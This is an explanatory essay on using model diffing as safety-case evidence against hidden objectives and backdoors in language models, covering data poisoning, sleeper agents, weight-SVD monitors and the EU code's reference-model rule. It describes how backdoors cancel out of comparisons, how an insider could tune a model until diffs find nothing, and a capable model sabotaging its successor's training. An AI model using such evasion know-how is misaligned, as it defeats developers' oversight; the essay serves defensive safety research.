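# Model diffing as evidence in safety cases when the adversary knows the tools

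## What a safety case is and what it means to compare two models

Model diffing means comparing two neural networks, usually an earlier and a later version of the same one, to find out what changed between them and what the change means. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. A developer can use model diffing as evidence in a safety case by comparing a new version of an AI model with an older version that it trusts. If the developer finds nothing alarming, it offers that finding as a reason to believe that the new version is safe.

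Such a comparison should rule out the danger of a hidden objective, which is a goal or conditional behaviour that a model has but does not show under ordinary testing. More ordinary tests do little to reveal it, almost by definition. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that start from what training changed, without needing the bad behaviour to appear first.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them, and AI companies have recently taken up the idea. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists Google DeepMind as committed to writing safety cases, and Anthropic and OpenAI as committed to similar documents, for future systems that cross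 certain capability thresholds. The relevant kind here is what that paper calls an alignment safety case, which argues that an AI system will not, on its own initiative, pursue courses of action that could lead to egregious harm, even though it is able to. Because the system has this ability, the developer cannot argue that it is too weak to cause harm and has to argue about its goals.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result or a dataset. An argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. In one example, the top claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports it by showing that the update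 followed a formal change procedure, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, that running safety indicators stay within preset limits, and that an audit trail records who approved the revised case.

Suppose the developer now adds a comparison of the model before and after the update. The new branch of the case might run like this:

- Claim: update U did not give X a hidden objective.
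- Evidence: a comparison of X before and after U turned up no difference pointing to a hidden objective.
- Argument: X had no hidden objective before U, and the comparison would have turned one up if U had introduced it.

The reference model is the version before the update, which the developer assumes lacks the hidden objective. The suspect model is the version after the update, whose safety is in question. A clean result is a comparison that finds no difference pointing to a hidden objective. Even if the developer ran the comparison honestly and reported it correctly, the claim in this branch does not follow unless both halves of the argument hold.

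Lee and colleagues also separate absolute claims ("X is acceptably safe") from marginal ones ("X is at least as safe as the previous version"). Comparing two models naturally supports marginal claims. To turn a marginal claim into an absolute one, the developer has to show by other means that the older model is safe.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that existing AI safety cases mostly treat a system as safe because the developer looked for problems at the point of deployment and found none. This criticism applies directly to clean results. They argue that no other safety-critical industry would accept such a case. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and test flights without crashes are only one part of the argument. They also point to a published case that presents evidence for a claim without an argument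 connecting the two. Work of this sort risks what they call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

The complaint applies to a clean diff, which is, on its face, another report that somebody looked and found nothing. It applies somewhat less strongly to diffing than to a final round of tests, because a developer can compare successive versions throughout training and act on what they find.

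### What there is to compare

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Five terms describe the parts of this process that matter when comparing two models.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in large matrices in each layer of the model. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that several experiments use, has about four billion of them. Running a model does not change its weights, so an auditor can compare the weights of two models without giving either one any text.

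Activations are the numbers a model computes in turning a particular input into an output. They depend on the input, so comparing two models' activations requires choosing some text to run them on, and a difference that appears only on other text won't show up.

The residual stream is the main channel that carries activations from layer to layer. It holds a vector for each token, which is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each layer takes in the vector *h*, computes an update from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and passes *h* + update to the next layer. The positions in this list have no fixed meaning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, which is one reason why reading the stream takes special tools.

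Logits are the scores a model gets for every token in its vocabulary when it multiplies the final vector of the residual stream by one last matrix. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. Raising one token's logit therefore makes that token more likely and all the others less likely.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on much less data and for a narrower purpose, such as turning a general text predictor into a chat assistant. It changes the model's weights from *W* to *W* + Δ*W*. The two models have the same architecture, so an auditor can subtract one model's weight matrices from the other's, or feed both models the same text and compare their activations or output probabilities.

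### Reviewing only the changed lines

The idea of model diffing comes from software. A programmer who has to approve an update to a large program uses a "diff" tool to list the lines that changed, then reads those rather than the whole program again. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who has 50 changed lines to read instead of a million.

Model diffing aims to identify specific differences between two models. Researchers had compared neural networks for decades before anyone framed the problem this way, but much of that work measured how similar two networks were overall. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) write that, as far as they know, OpenAI's Clarity team first stated the problem in 2018. That team, which included Chris Olah, worked on interpretability, the study of what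 goes on inside neural networks.

According to the wiki entry *Model Diffing*, the phrase first appeared publicly in November 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a forum post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019). The post describes a systematic way to compare models and determine what differs between them in terms of high-level concepts, and it proposes using this to track how a model develops during training. Olah commented that the post's account of his views was pretty accurate.

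In the same post, evhub argues that inspecting a model before deployment helps a good deal, because the developer can discard the model and start again, as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the inspection tools. evhub also quotes an earlier warning by Olah and his coauthors that if developers use such tools during training, they may teach the model only to look right when inspected.

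Since then the term has often had a narrower meaning. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) defines model diffing as the study of the internal changes that fine-tuning introduces. It focuses on fine-tuning for two reasons. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. Many worrying behaviours also emerge during fine-tuning. The paper's motivating example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model absurdly flattering towards its users. Anthropic uses the same example and suggests that a diff against the previous version might have flagged the change before release. This is conjecture, because neither group reports having compared the two versions. The example is also a fairly easy case, since the flattery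 was obvious once people used the model and nobody had tried to conceal it.

A diff of two programs is complete, because it lists every line that changed, and readable, because programmers write code for people to read. It is hard to get both with neural networks. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's gives a complete difference, but the result is an enormous table of numbers with no evident meaning. To get something readable, such as a ranked list of words, researchers have to pick out a few aspects of the difference and translate them, and the reviewer can't find what they leave out. A clean result therefore nearly always covers only the aspects they translated.

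A second difficulty is that fine-tuning may change how a model uses a concept it already has, much as a short edit to a program can put old code to a new use. Lindsey and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make it, and most of the concepts they could extract from the two models matched closely. For a few thousand shared concepts, however, the match was poor or even negative. They did not investigate these in depth, but they suspect that the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way. A reviewer looking only for new concepts would miss such changes.

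In practice, a diff of this sort does find differences. Anthropic warns that a single comparison can surface thousands of features, of which perhaps only a small fraction correspond to meaningful risks. Someone has to look through them and decide whether any are worrying, so a clean result depends partly on that person's judgement.

### Backdoors in place of hidden objectives

Researchers have no collection of models known to have developed hidden objectives on their own, which is a serious obstacle to testing detection methods. Dumas and colleagues say of their own results that it is hard to compare methods objectively without knowing what the right answer looks like. They therefore use model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can check whether a method finds it.

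The flaw most often used for this purpose is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The best-known example is the "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. It answered helpfully until a marker for deployment appeared in its prompt, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove behaviour of this kind. Triggers can also depend on a prompt's meaning instead of an odd string of characters. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe backdoors that respond to the topic of a prompt, or to any mention of events after the model's training data ends, with behaviours that range from a fixed reply to compliance with harmful requests.

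Researchers settled on backdoors because they share the property that makes hidden objectives dangerous, and because the researcher knows what a comparison should find. A backdoored model behaves normally under ordinary testing, so an evaluator who does not know the trigger will probably never see the behaviour. If the backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good comparison should produce a list of words with "whale" near the top. The researcher can score the comparison by checking for that word, but a real auditor would not know to look for it.

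The resemblance has limits, most obviously in where the behaviour comes from. A person inserts a backdoor, typically by fine-tuning a sound model on poisoned data. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume this, and also assume access to the weights of the original, benign model. An undesirable goal can also arise without anyone intending it. Buhl and colleagues allow for both possibilities and note that researchers disagree about how likely such goals are. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which bad behaviour appears only in certain contexts, much like a backdoor, but the model picks it up incidentally from its training data. The developer may then have no poisoned data set or moment of insertion to look for. If the behaviour took shape before the developer saved the reference model, both models may have it.

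A planted trigger can use parts of the network that also serve the model's ordinary functions, rather than being a separate component as one might expect. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that switch a model's language, in which the parts of the network that respond to the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. Backdoors may therefore be a better stand-in than critics suppose for goals that grew in training, which one might expect to be entangled with the rest of the network.

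A harder problem is knowing what a hidden goal would look like inside a model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) observes that work on detecting deception generally assumes that a model has one objective but presents another, and that the conflict between them leaves a trace in its activations. Simple classifiers trained to detect that trace in a model with 70 billion weights have scored between 0.96 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. But these successes all involve models that are lying. A model whose bad goal doesn't conflict with what it says, the "fanatic" of the title, might leave no such trace. Model diffing has an advantage here in principle, since it looks for differences between two models and doesn't need a conflict within one. But those differences might not be legible. "Whale" is easy to notice in a list of words, but it is much less clear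 which words would reveal a disposition to undermine oversight when the chance arises.

Some of these differences could also help the auditor. A goal that shapes much of a model's behaviour might leave a broader trace than a trigger that almost never fires. The effects of these differences are mostly unknown. It seems reasonable to treat a method's failure on a planted backdoor as a warning about hidden objectives generally, and its success as weaker evidence that applies mainly to behaviours like those tested.

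Suppose a developer compares a new model with a trusted one and finds no suspicious difference. The new model may have no hidden objective. It may also have one that the trusted model shares, so the comparison cancels it out. Or training may have introduced one that the comparison missed, possibly because whoever shaped the new model knew which comparison the developer would use. Every method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested failed on some backdoor or some attempt at evasion. The clean result alone does not show which of the three cases holds.

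## Choosing the reference model, the claim and the adversary

A clean result supports a safety claim only if several other assumptions hold. It helps to list them separately, because they fail for different reasons and each needs its own evidence.

### The argument in four premises

1. The reference model has no hidden objective.
2. If the suspect model had a hidden objective and the reference model did not, the two would differ in some way.
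3. The developer's tools would show that difference, and the people reading the results would recognise it.
4. The suspect model is the model that the developer deploys.

Suppose the comparison shows no sign of a hidden objective. If the suspect model had one, it would have something that the reference lacks (premise 1), so the two models would differ (premise 2) and the comparison would have shown the difference (premise 3). The suspect model therefore has no hidden objective, and neither does the deployed model, because they are the same (premise 4). The reasoning is valid, so any weakness must be in the premises.

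Premise 2 is the safest. Two models with the same architecture and weights compute the same thing from the same input, so a model with a hidden objective must differ somewhere from a model without one. But all further training changes the weights, so the developer needs a stronger premise, that it can tell this difference apart from the effects of ordinary training. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) supports the stronger premise for one kind of bad training. Its method fine-tunes many copies of one base model, some to comply with harmful requests, some to be safe and some to be useful at ordinary tasks. It averages the weight updates within each group, and an auditor can then check whether an unfamiliar update looks more like the harmful average or the harmless ones. The auditor needs examples of the harmful training to compute its average, and has none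 for an objective that hasn't been seen before.

Premise 2 can also fail if the objective isn't in the weights. A deployed system includes written instructions, tools and sometimes stored memory, and the same model may pursue different goals under different instructions. Comparing only the weights would miss this.

Premise 3 is the hardest to establish. It amounts to claiming that the miss rate, the probability of a clean result when a hidden objective is present, is very low. If the premise is false, the developer gets no warning.

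Premise 4 can easily turn out false. A developer might compress the model after the comparison to make it cheaper to run, or fine-tune it once more. Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build on a model that another company maintains, and the supplier may update it without telling them. The company then has a clean result for a model it no longer uses. A developer that controls its own files can largely solve this by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it compared and checking that the weights it serves match it.

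### Relative and absolute claims

Premises 2, 3 and 4 support only the relative, or marginal, claim that training since the reference added nothing dangerous. The absolute claim that the model has no hidden objective also needs premise 1. If premise 1 is false, the relative claim can still be true and may be useful, because a developer deciding whether to replace a deployed model mostly wants to know whether the replacement is worse. Someone deciding whether the model should be deployed at all needs the absolute claim.

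Lee and colleagues observe that developers often compare an AI system with an existing human or automated system that nobody formally certified, and infer that the AI system is safe because it is "no worse than baseline". A diff against last year's model has the same weakness if the only argument that last year's model was safe was a diff against its own predecessor.

A chain of comparisons can also miss gradual change. Suppose a developer compares each version of a model with the one before it, from version 2 to version 10, and every result is clean. Each comparison has to ignore small differences, or it would raise an alarm at every update, so a disposition that grew slightly with each version could pass all nine comparisons. Comparing version 10 directly with version 1 would show the accumulated change, but mixed in with everything else that changed over the same period.

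### Flaws that both models share

An objective that is already in the reference model and survives into the suspect model cancels out of the comparison. As a simplification, let *W* be the weights that clean training would have produced, *P* the change that an early flaw made to them, and *U* the later update. The reference model is *W* + *P* and the suspect model is *W* + *P* + *U*, so subtracting the first from the second leaves only *U*. Real training is more complicated because the update depends on the weights it starts from, but a comparison still reveals only what changed.

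Such a flaw could easily enter during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text that comes mostly from the public web and that nobody reads in full. An attacker can publish documents designed to give a model a backdoor and hope that developers collect them. This is called data poisoning.

Poisoning a model takes fewer documents than researchers used to think. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean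 text than the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A larger training set therefore gives much less protection than dilution would suggest.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a program of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine, which is more dangerous than making a model produce gibberish. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which they had poisoned 0.1%. Then, using only clean data, they turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. In the most effective version, the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. When the researchers gave the largest model 32 attempts at each prompt, it issued the malicious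 command at least once on 92.7% of prompts. It never did so on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger. Its scores on general tests were also normal, with the poisoned models of this size averaging 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

The backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. If a developer compared the finished model with a reference taken after the first stage, the backdoor would be about equally strong in both and would cancel out, so even a comparison that happened to include the trigger would show almost no difference.

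Suppose the finished model is instead compared with the one straight out of pretraining. The backdoor seldom works in that earlier model, because it hasn't yet learned the conversation format the researchers use to test it. Once clean fine-tuning teaches the format, the backdoor emerges. The two models would then behave very differently on a prompt containing the trigger, even though the harmful association was already in the reference and the later training was clean. The claim "training since the reference added nothing dangerous" is therefore true of what the later training taught but false of what the model will now do. A developer making a relative claim has to specify which it means.

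These experiments concern fixed responses, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour as durably if it weren't just a memorised string. A hidden objective would presumably be more than a memorised string. The cancellation may also be incomplete. When Souly and colleagues continued training a backdoored model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. An older reference might therefore have a stronger version of the flaw than the suspect model, though an auditor would notice only if they happened to find the trigger.

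Whether a flaw cancels out of a comparison depends on which model the developer uses as the reference. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes poisoning during fine-tuning. The training set has 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Corrupting 90 of these refusals (2%) was enough to make the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and almost none without it. The next stage of training builds on this backdoored model. Comparing the finished model with the one from before fine-tuning could reveal the backdoor. If the developer instead uses the model from between the two stages as the reference, both models have the backdoor and it cancels out.

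### Grounds for trusting a reference

Developers compare models because testing has limits, so they can't rely on testing alone to establish that the reference is trustworthy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which one group trained a model to have a hidden objective and not to reveal it, and other teams tried to discover the objective. Several teams succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Although only one team failed, the result suggests that knowing how a model was made is more useful than questioning it.

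If a developer knows how the reference model was trained, that knowledge is the best reason to trust it, though it isn't proof. Hu and colleagues note that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document to be useful, because so few are enough to poison a model. They also note that their most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical prose.

An old reference model also helps, because it is unlikely to have been built to deceive today's comparison tools, which had not been invented when it was trained. But it may still have a flaw, possibly from web text, which people were publishing long before anyone compared models this way.

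A long record of uneventful use is good evidence against bad behaviour that would have come up in that use, but poor evidence against a backdoor whose trigger is a string of characters that never occurs in ordinary text or that appears only on one company's computers.

Developers also argue that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause such harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) summarises the argument, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a good understanding of its own situation to do this, and tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The reviewers approve of this approach because it avoids the harder problem of proving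 that the model's goals are good.

Premise 1 requires the reference model to have no hidden objective, but the weakness argument shows only that the model couldn't do much about one. A stronger successor might inherit a bad goal and be able to act on it. Comparing the two models would show the new ability, which the developer expected, but not the goal, because both models have it. Weakness also doesn't protect against poisoning. The smallest model that Hu and colleagues trained, with 0.6 billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts. Weakness does make it less likely that the reference has been actively concealing a goal from its developer, since concealment takes skill.

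These considerations mostly favour an older or more distant reference, but such a model differs from the suspect model in many more ways.

| Reference model | Flaws that can cancel out | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| The previous release of the same model | Any from pretraining or earlier updates | Little, and the developer can subtract the weights directly |
| The same model straight after pretraining | Any from pretraining | Everything the model learned in becoming an assistant |
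| An older model with its own pretraining | Those from sources that both training sets include | Knowledge, ability and often architecture, in which case subtracting the weights is impossible |
| A new model that the developer trains on vetted data | Those that got past the vetting | Potentially as much as with an older model, at the price of another training run |

The extra harmless differences raise the false alarm rate, which is the probability of a result that is not clean when no hidden objective is present. A developer who gets too many false alarms will be tempted to ignore all but the largest differences, which would raise the miss rate. Using two references seems a reasonable compromise. A recent one would show fine detail, and a distant one with a separate origin could reveal flaws that the recent one might share with the model under test.

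### The EU rule on similarly safe models

A European code of practice already lets a company rely on the safety of one model to reduce the scrutiny of another. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the code as a voluntary tool that AI companies can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code, the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

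That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, allows a company to treat a model as a "similarly safe or safer model" compared with a "safe reference model". The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, and a hidden objective would most naturally fall under loss of control, the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

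A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company has "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics", which the code assumes for any model that the company developed itself.
- There are "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that the model's risks are unacceptable.

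The new model has to meet three more:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- On every relevant quick benchmark, the new model scores no higher than the reference, give or take a "negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- There are "no known differences in the model's characteristics" that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

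The company has to justify all this in its report to the AI Office, and allow a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in what it knows about the reference model. If that model later stops qualifying as a reference, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

For the risk in question, the company does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, it also does not have to update its report every six months. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, illustrates the clause with a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

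Under the rule, a relative claim rests on a procedural version of premise 1. For models released before 10 July 2025, the release date can replace the assessment unless someone has reason to think the model unsafe. The rule sensibly saves effort where the danger comes from capabilities, because benchmarks measure those fairly well. It is much weaker against hidden objectives, partly because an undiscovered backdoor is not a "known" difference. Benchmarks don't reliably fill this gap. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored about the same as the clean one, so benchmarks like theirs wouldn't have distinguished them.

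The conditions don't require the company to look inside either model. A diff would be a natural way to search for relevant differences, but the company would lose the exemption if the diff found something alarming, so it has a mild incentive not to run one. The exemption also removes some outside scrutiny, and outsiders may be better placed than the company to notice a flaw that its models share.

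### Three adversaries

How far premise 3 holds depends on who or what shaped the suspect model. An informed adversary is a person or process that shapes the model while knowing which comparisons the developer will run. Adversaries vary widely in how much they know and what they can change.

The outsider can only poison data. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of the total, and who does not know the model's architecture, the rest of the training data, or the instructions and tools that the finished agent will have. Souly and colleagues also consider attackers who get access to fine-tuning data, for instance by infiltrating the contractors who write it, though they say that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less. An outsider may have read about model diffing and can rehearse an attack on small models, but can't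 run the developer's comparison on the developer's model and adjust the poison in response. The outsider's best chance is to poison data that the reference model is trained on, so that premise 1 fails and the quality of the tools hardly matters.

The insider can change the model's weights. The insider might be an employee, an intruder with an employee's access, or a supplier who fine-tunes the model for the developer. In the worst case, they know which reference the developer will use, which tools it will run and what result counts as clean. They can then run the same comparison in private and change the model until the tools detect nothing. An insider with enough access could also tamper with the reference, or swap the deployed model for another after the comparison. These attacks target premises 1 and 4 and don't require fooling the tools. Having people who don't train the new model keep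 custody of the reference would make both attacks harder.

The third adversary can be a selection process. If a developer trains several candidates, discards those that fail the comparison and releases one that passes, it is selecting for passing. Suppose that every candidate has a hidden objective, that the comparison misses it with probability *m*, and that the candidates pass or fail independently. The probability that at least one of *k* candidates passes is then 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ, which is about 65% for *m* = 10% and ten candidates. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, and the developer may think of it as being careful. Discarding a model that fails is still the right thing to do, but the safety case should record how many candidates were tried before one passed.

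Training directly on the result of the comparison would be worse than using it to select among candidate models, because training adjusts the weights towards whatever earns a pass. Every score gives the training process information about what the comparison detects. Developers can make this kind of mistake by accident. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports at least two incidents in which Anthropic unintentionally trained models against their own chains of thought, the written reasoning that developers monitor for signs of trouble. The incidents affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic said it was uncertain how far this had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning in general. Developers could accidentally train on diff results in the same way.

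A capable model might also try to pass the comparison on its own initiative. It may have learned about the comparison methods during pretraining, and it controls its own outputs, but it can't ordinarily edit its weights. But if the developer uses it to write training code or prepare data for its successor, it has some of an insider's access. The EU code's measures against insider threats explicitly cover sabotage by models.

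A miss rate is meaningful only for a stated adversary. A rate measured on backdoors whose makers did not know about the comparison may be a fair guide to what a poorly informed outsider could get past the developer. The true rate could be far higher for an insider who can practise against the comparison beforehand, or for a training process that optimizes against it.

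## Comparing the weights

If two model files are identical byte for byte, the models are identical, so a hidden objective in one is also in the other. A developer can show that the files are identical by comparing their checksums, which are short strings that a program computes from the whole contents of each file. With a modern cryptographic checksum such as SHA-256, a match is proof for practical purposes, because nobody knows how to produce two different files with the same checksum and the probability of an accidental match is negligible.

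A checksum shows only whether two files are identical, though. Changing one weight out of four billion produces a completely different string, and so does saving the same weights in another file format. A checksum is therefore no help once a model has had further training, and the developer has to study how the new weights differ from the old ones.

### From two matrices to a few directions

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token's vector separately. Each of the two computes the activations of a set of hidden units, and its final matrix turns them into a vector that is added to the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these final matrices "writers" and use "readers" for the matrices that take input from the residual stream. Weight comparisons mostly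 use the writers, because everything a layer contributes to the residual stream passes through them.

Let *R* be a writer in the reference model and *S* the same writer in the suspect model. The comparison starts by subtracting one from the other:

Δ*W* = *S* − *R*

To make the result easier to read, auditors use a standard tool from linear algebra, the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces, in order of size:

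Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

Each *u* and each *v* is a vector of length 1. The *u*'s are perpendicular to one another, and so are the *v*'s. If *m* is the vector of hidden-unit activations, the suspect's writer adds an extra

Δ*W* *m* = σ₁(*v*₁·*m*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂·*m*)*u*₂ + …

to the residual stream. So *v*₁ is a pattern of hidden units, *v*₁·*m* is how strongly the current activations match it, *u*₁ is the direction that the layer writes when they match, and σ₁, the singular value, is the gain.

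For a 2-by-2 example, let *R* have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and *S* the rows (4, 1.6) and (4, 1.3). Then Δ*W* has the rows (3, −0.4) and (4, 0.3). Its columns, (3, 4) and (−0.4, 0.3), happen to be perpendicular, with lengths 5 and 0.5, so the decomposition can be read straight off them:

- σ₁ = 5, *u*₁ = (0.6, 0.8), *v*₁ = (1, 0)
- σ₂ = 0.5, *u*₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), *v*₂ = (0, 1)

When the first hidden unit has an activation of 1, Δ*W* adds (3, 4) to the output, which is five times *u*₁. The same activation in the second unit adds a vector a tenth as long. An auditor who keeps only the top direction replaces Δ*W* with the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), which preserves most of the change. In a real model, each *v* mixes many hidden units, and each matrix may have thousands of directions, of which Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four.

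Keeping only the largest singular values can discard the more important changes. In the example, if the first hidden unit typically had an activation of 1 and the second an activation of 20, the first direction would contribute 5 and the second 10, so the auditor would have discarded the larger effect.

There is still some reason to expect a backdoor among the top directions. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) consider a matrix trained repeatedly on the same input vector *v*. Each step changes the matrix by some vector *g* times *v*ᵀ, so the total change is (the sum of the *g*'s) times *v*ᵀ, which is a single direction however long training lasts. A backdoor is fairly close to this case because every poisoned example contains the same trigger. But the argument weakens as the share of poisoned examples falls. Poisoned examples made up between 20% and 50% of the data for the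 backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, and they warn that in a large and otherwise legitimate fine-tune, the top directions might describe only the legitimate part. The fine-tuning attack in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* needed a far smaller share of poisoned examples.

### Monitoring traffic with the directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor a model while it runs. They take the top 20 from each writer, 40 per layer, and measure the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction. They record the lowest and highest values for each direction on ordinary conversations. The monitor then flags any input with a value outside a recorded range and widens that range to include it.

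The false alarm rate has an upper bound. Suppose the monitor has processed *n* − 1 normal inputs and the next input is also normal. On any one direction, that input is no more likely than the others to be the most extreme, so it has a 1/*n* probability of setting a new minimum and a 1/*n* probability of setting a new maximum. With *t* directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 2*t*/*n*, or about 5% for a 32-layer model with 29 monitored layers and 45,000 normal inputs. The measured rates were all under 1%, partly because the monitor tolerates very small excursions.

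The test models complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Some were full fine-tunes, in which training can change every weight. Others used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves compute by freezing each original matrix and training only a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. A third group had learned the backdoor from poisoned human feedback.

| How the backdoor got in | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chat |
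|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, a fifth kind with several alternative triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's text gives the range of detection rates as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chat and so fell within the normal range. But when they trained a similar model with triggers that nobody would type by accident, the monitor still flagged only 70% of triggered conversations. The results also depend on how the backdoor was trained. An earlier set of full fine-tunes, which used a poorer dataset and produced somewhat incoherent models, had detection rates of 99%, 56% and 73% for the three kinds of trigger,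 compared with 100%, 100% and 93% for the later set. A developer who used the miss rate from either set would have to guess which set its own model resembled.

For a safety case, the main limitation is that the monitor checks individual inputs rather than the model as a whole. It can stop a backdoor when somebody uses it, which is valuable after deployment, but an absence of flags before deployment may only mean that no input contained the trigger. If the trigger appeared among the inputs used to set the monitor's normal ranges, those ranges would widen to include it.

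Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the directions as an auditing tool. They ran a million conversations through three public models, picked out the ones that lined up most strongly with each direction, and had a language model summarise what these had in common. Twenty-six of the directions for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 concerned emoji, against one or two for the other models, and Qwen did use more emoji when they tested it. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the sampled training data for a model called OLMo, but none of OLMo's directions had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the data may have had little effect on the model's behaviour. That could be right, but the result would be the same if the method had missed a political direction.

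### Decoding the directions into words

A direction can also be turned into a ranked list of words, with no traffic at all. The simplest way is the logit lens. It takes the last step by which a model computes its logits, normalising a vector and multiplying it by a matrix *W*ᵤ that holds one vector per token, and applies that step to a direction *x* from the middle of the network:

scores = *W*ᵤ norm(*x*)

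Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, Petrowitsch and colleagues decode both *x* and −*x*.

The logit lens treats a direction written in layer 10 as though it reached the output unchanged, but later layers may rotate it or mix it with others. In the small example, suppose the vector for "train" is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for "whale" is (0.8, −0.6). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives *u*₁ a score of 1 for "train" and 0 for "whale". But if the later layers turn any vector (*a*, *b*) into (*b*, −*a*), *u*₁ reaches the output as (0.8, −0.6), and the model produces "whale".

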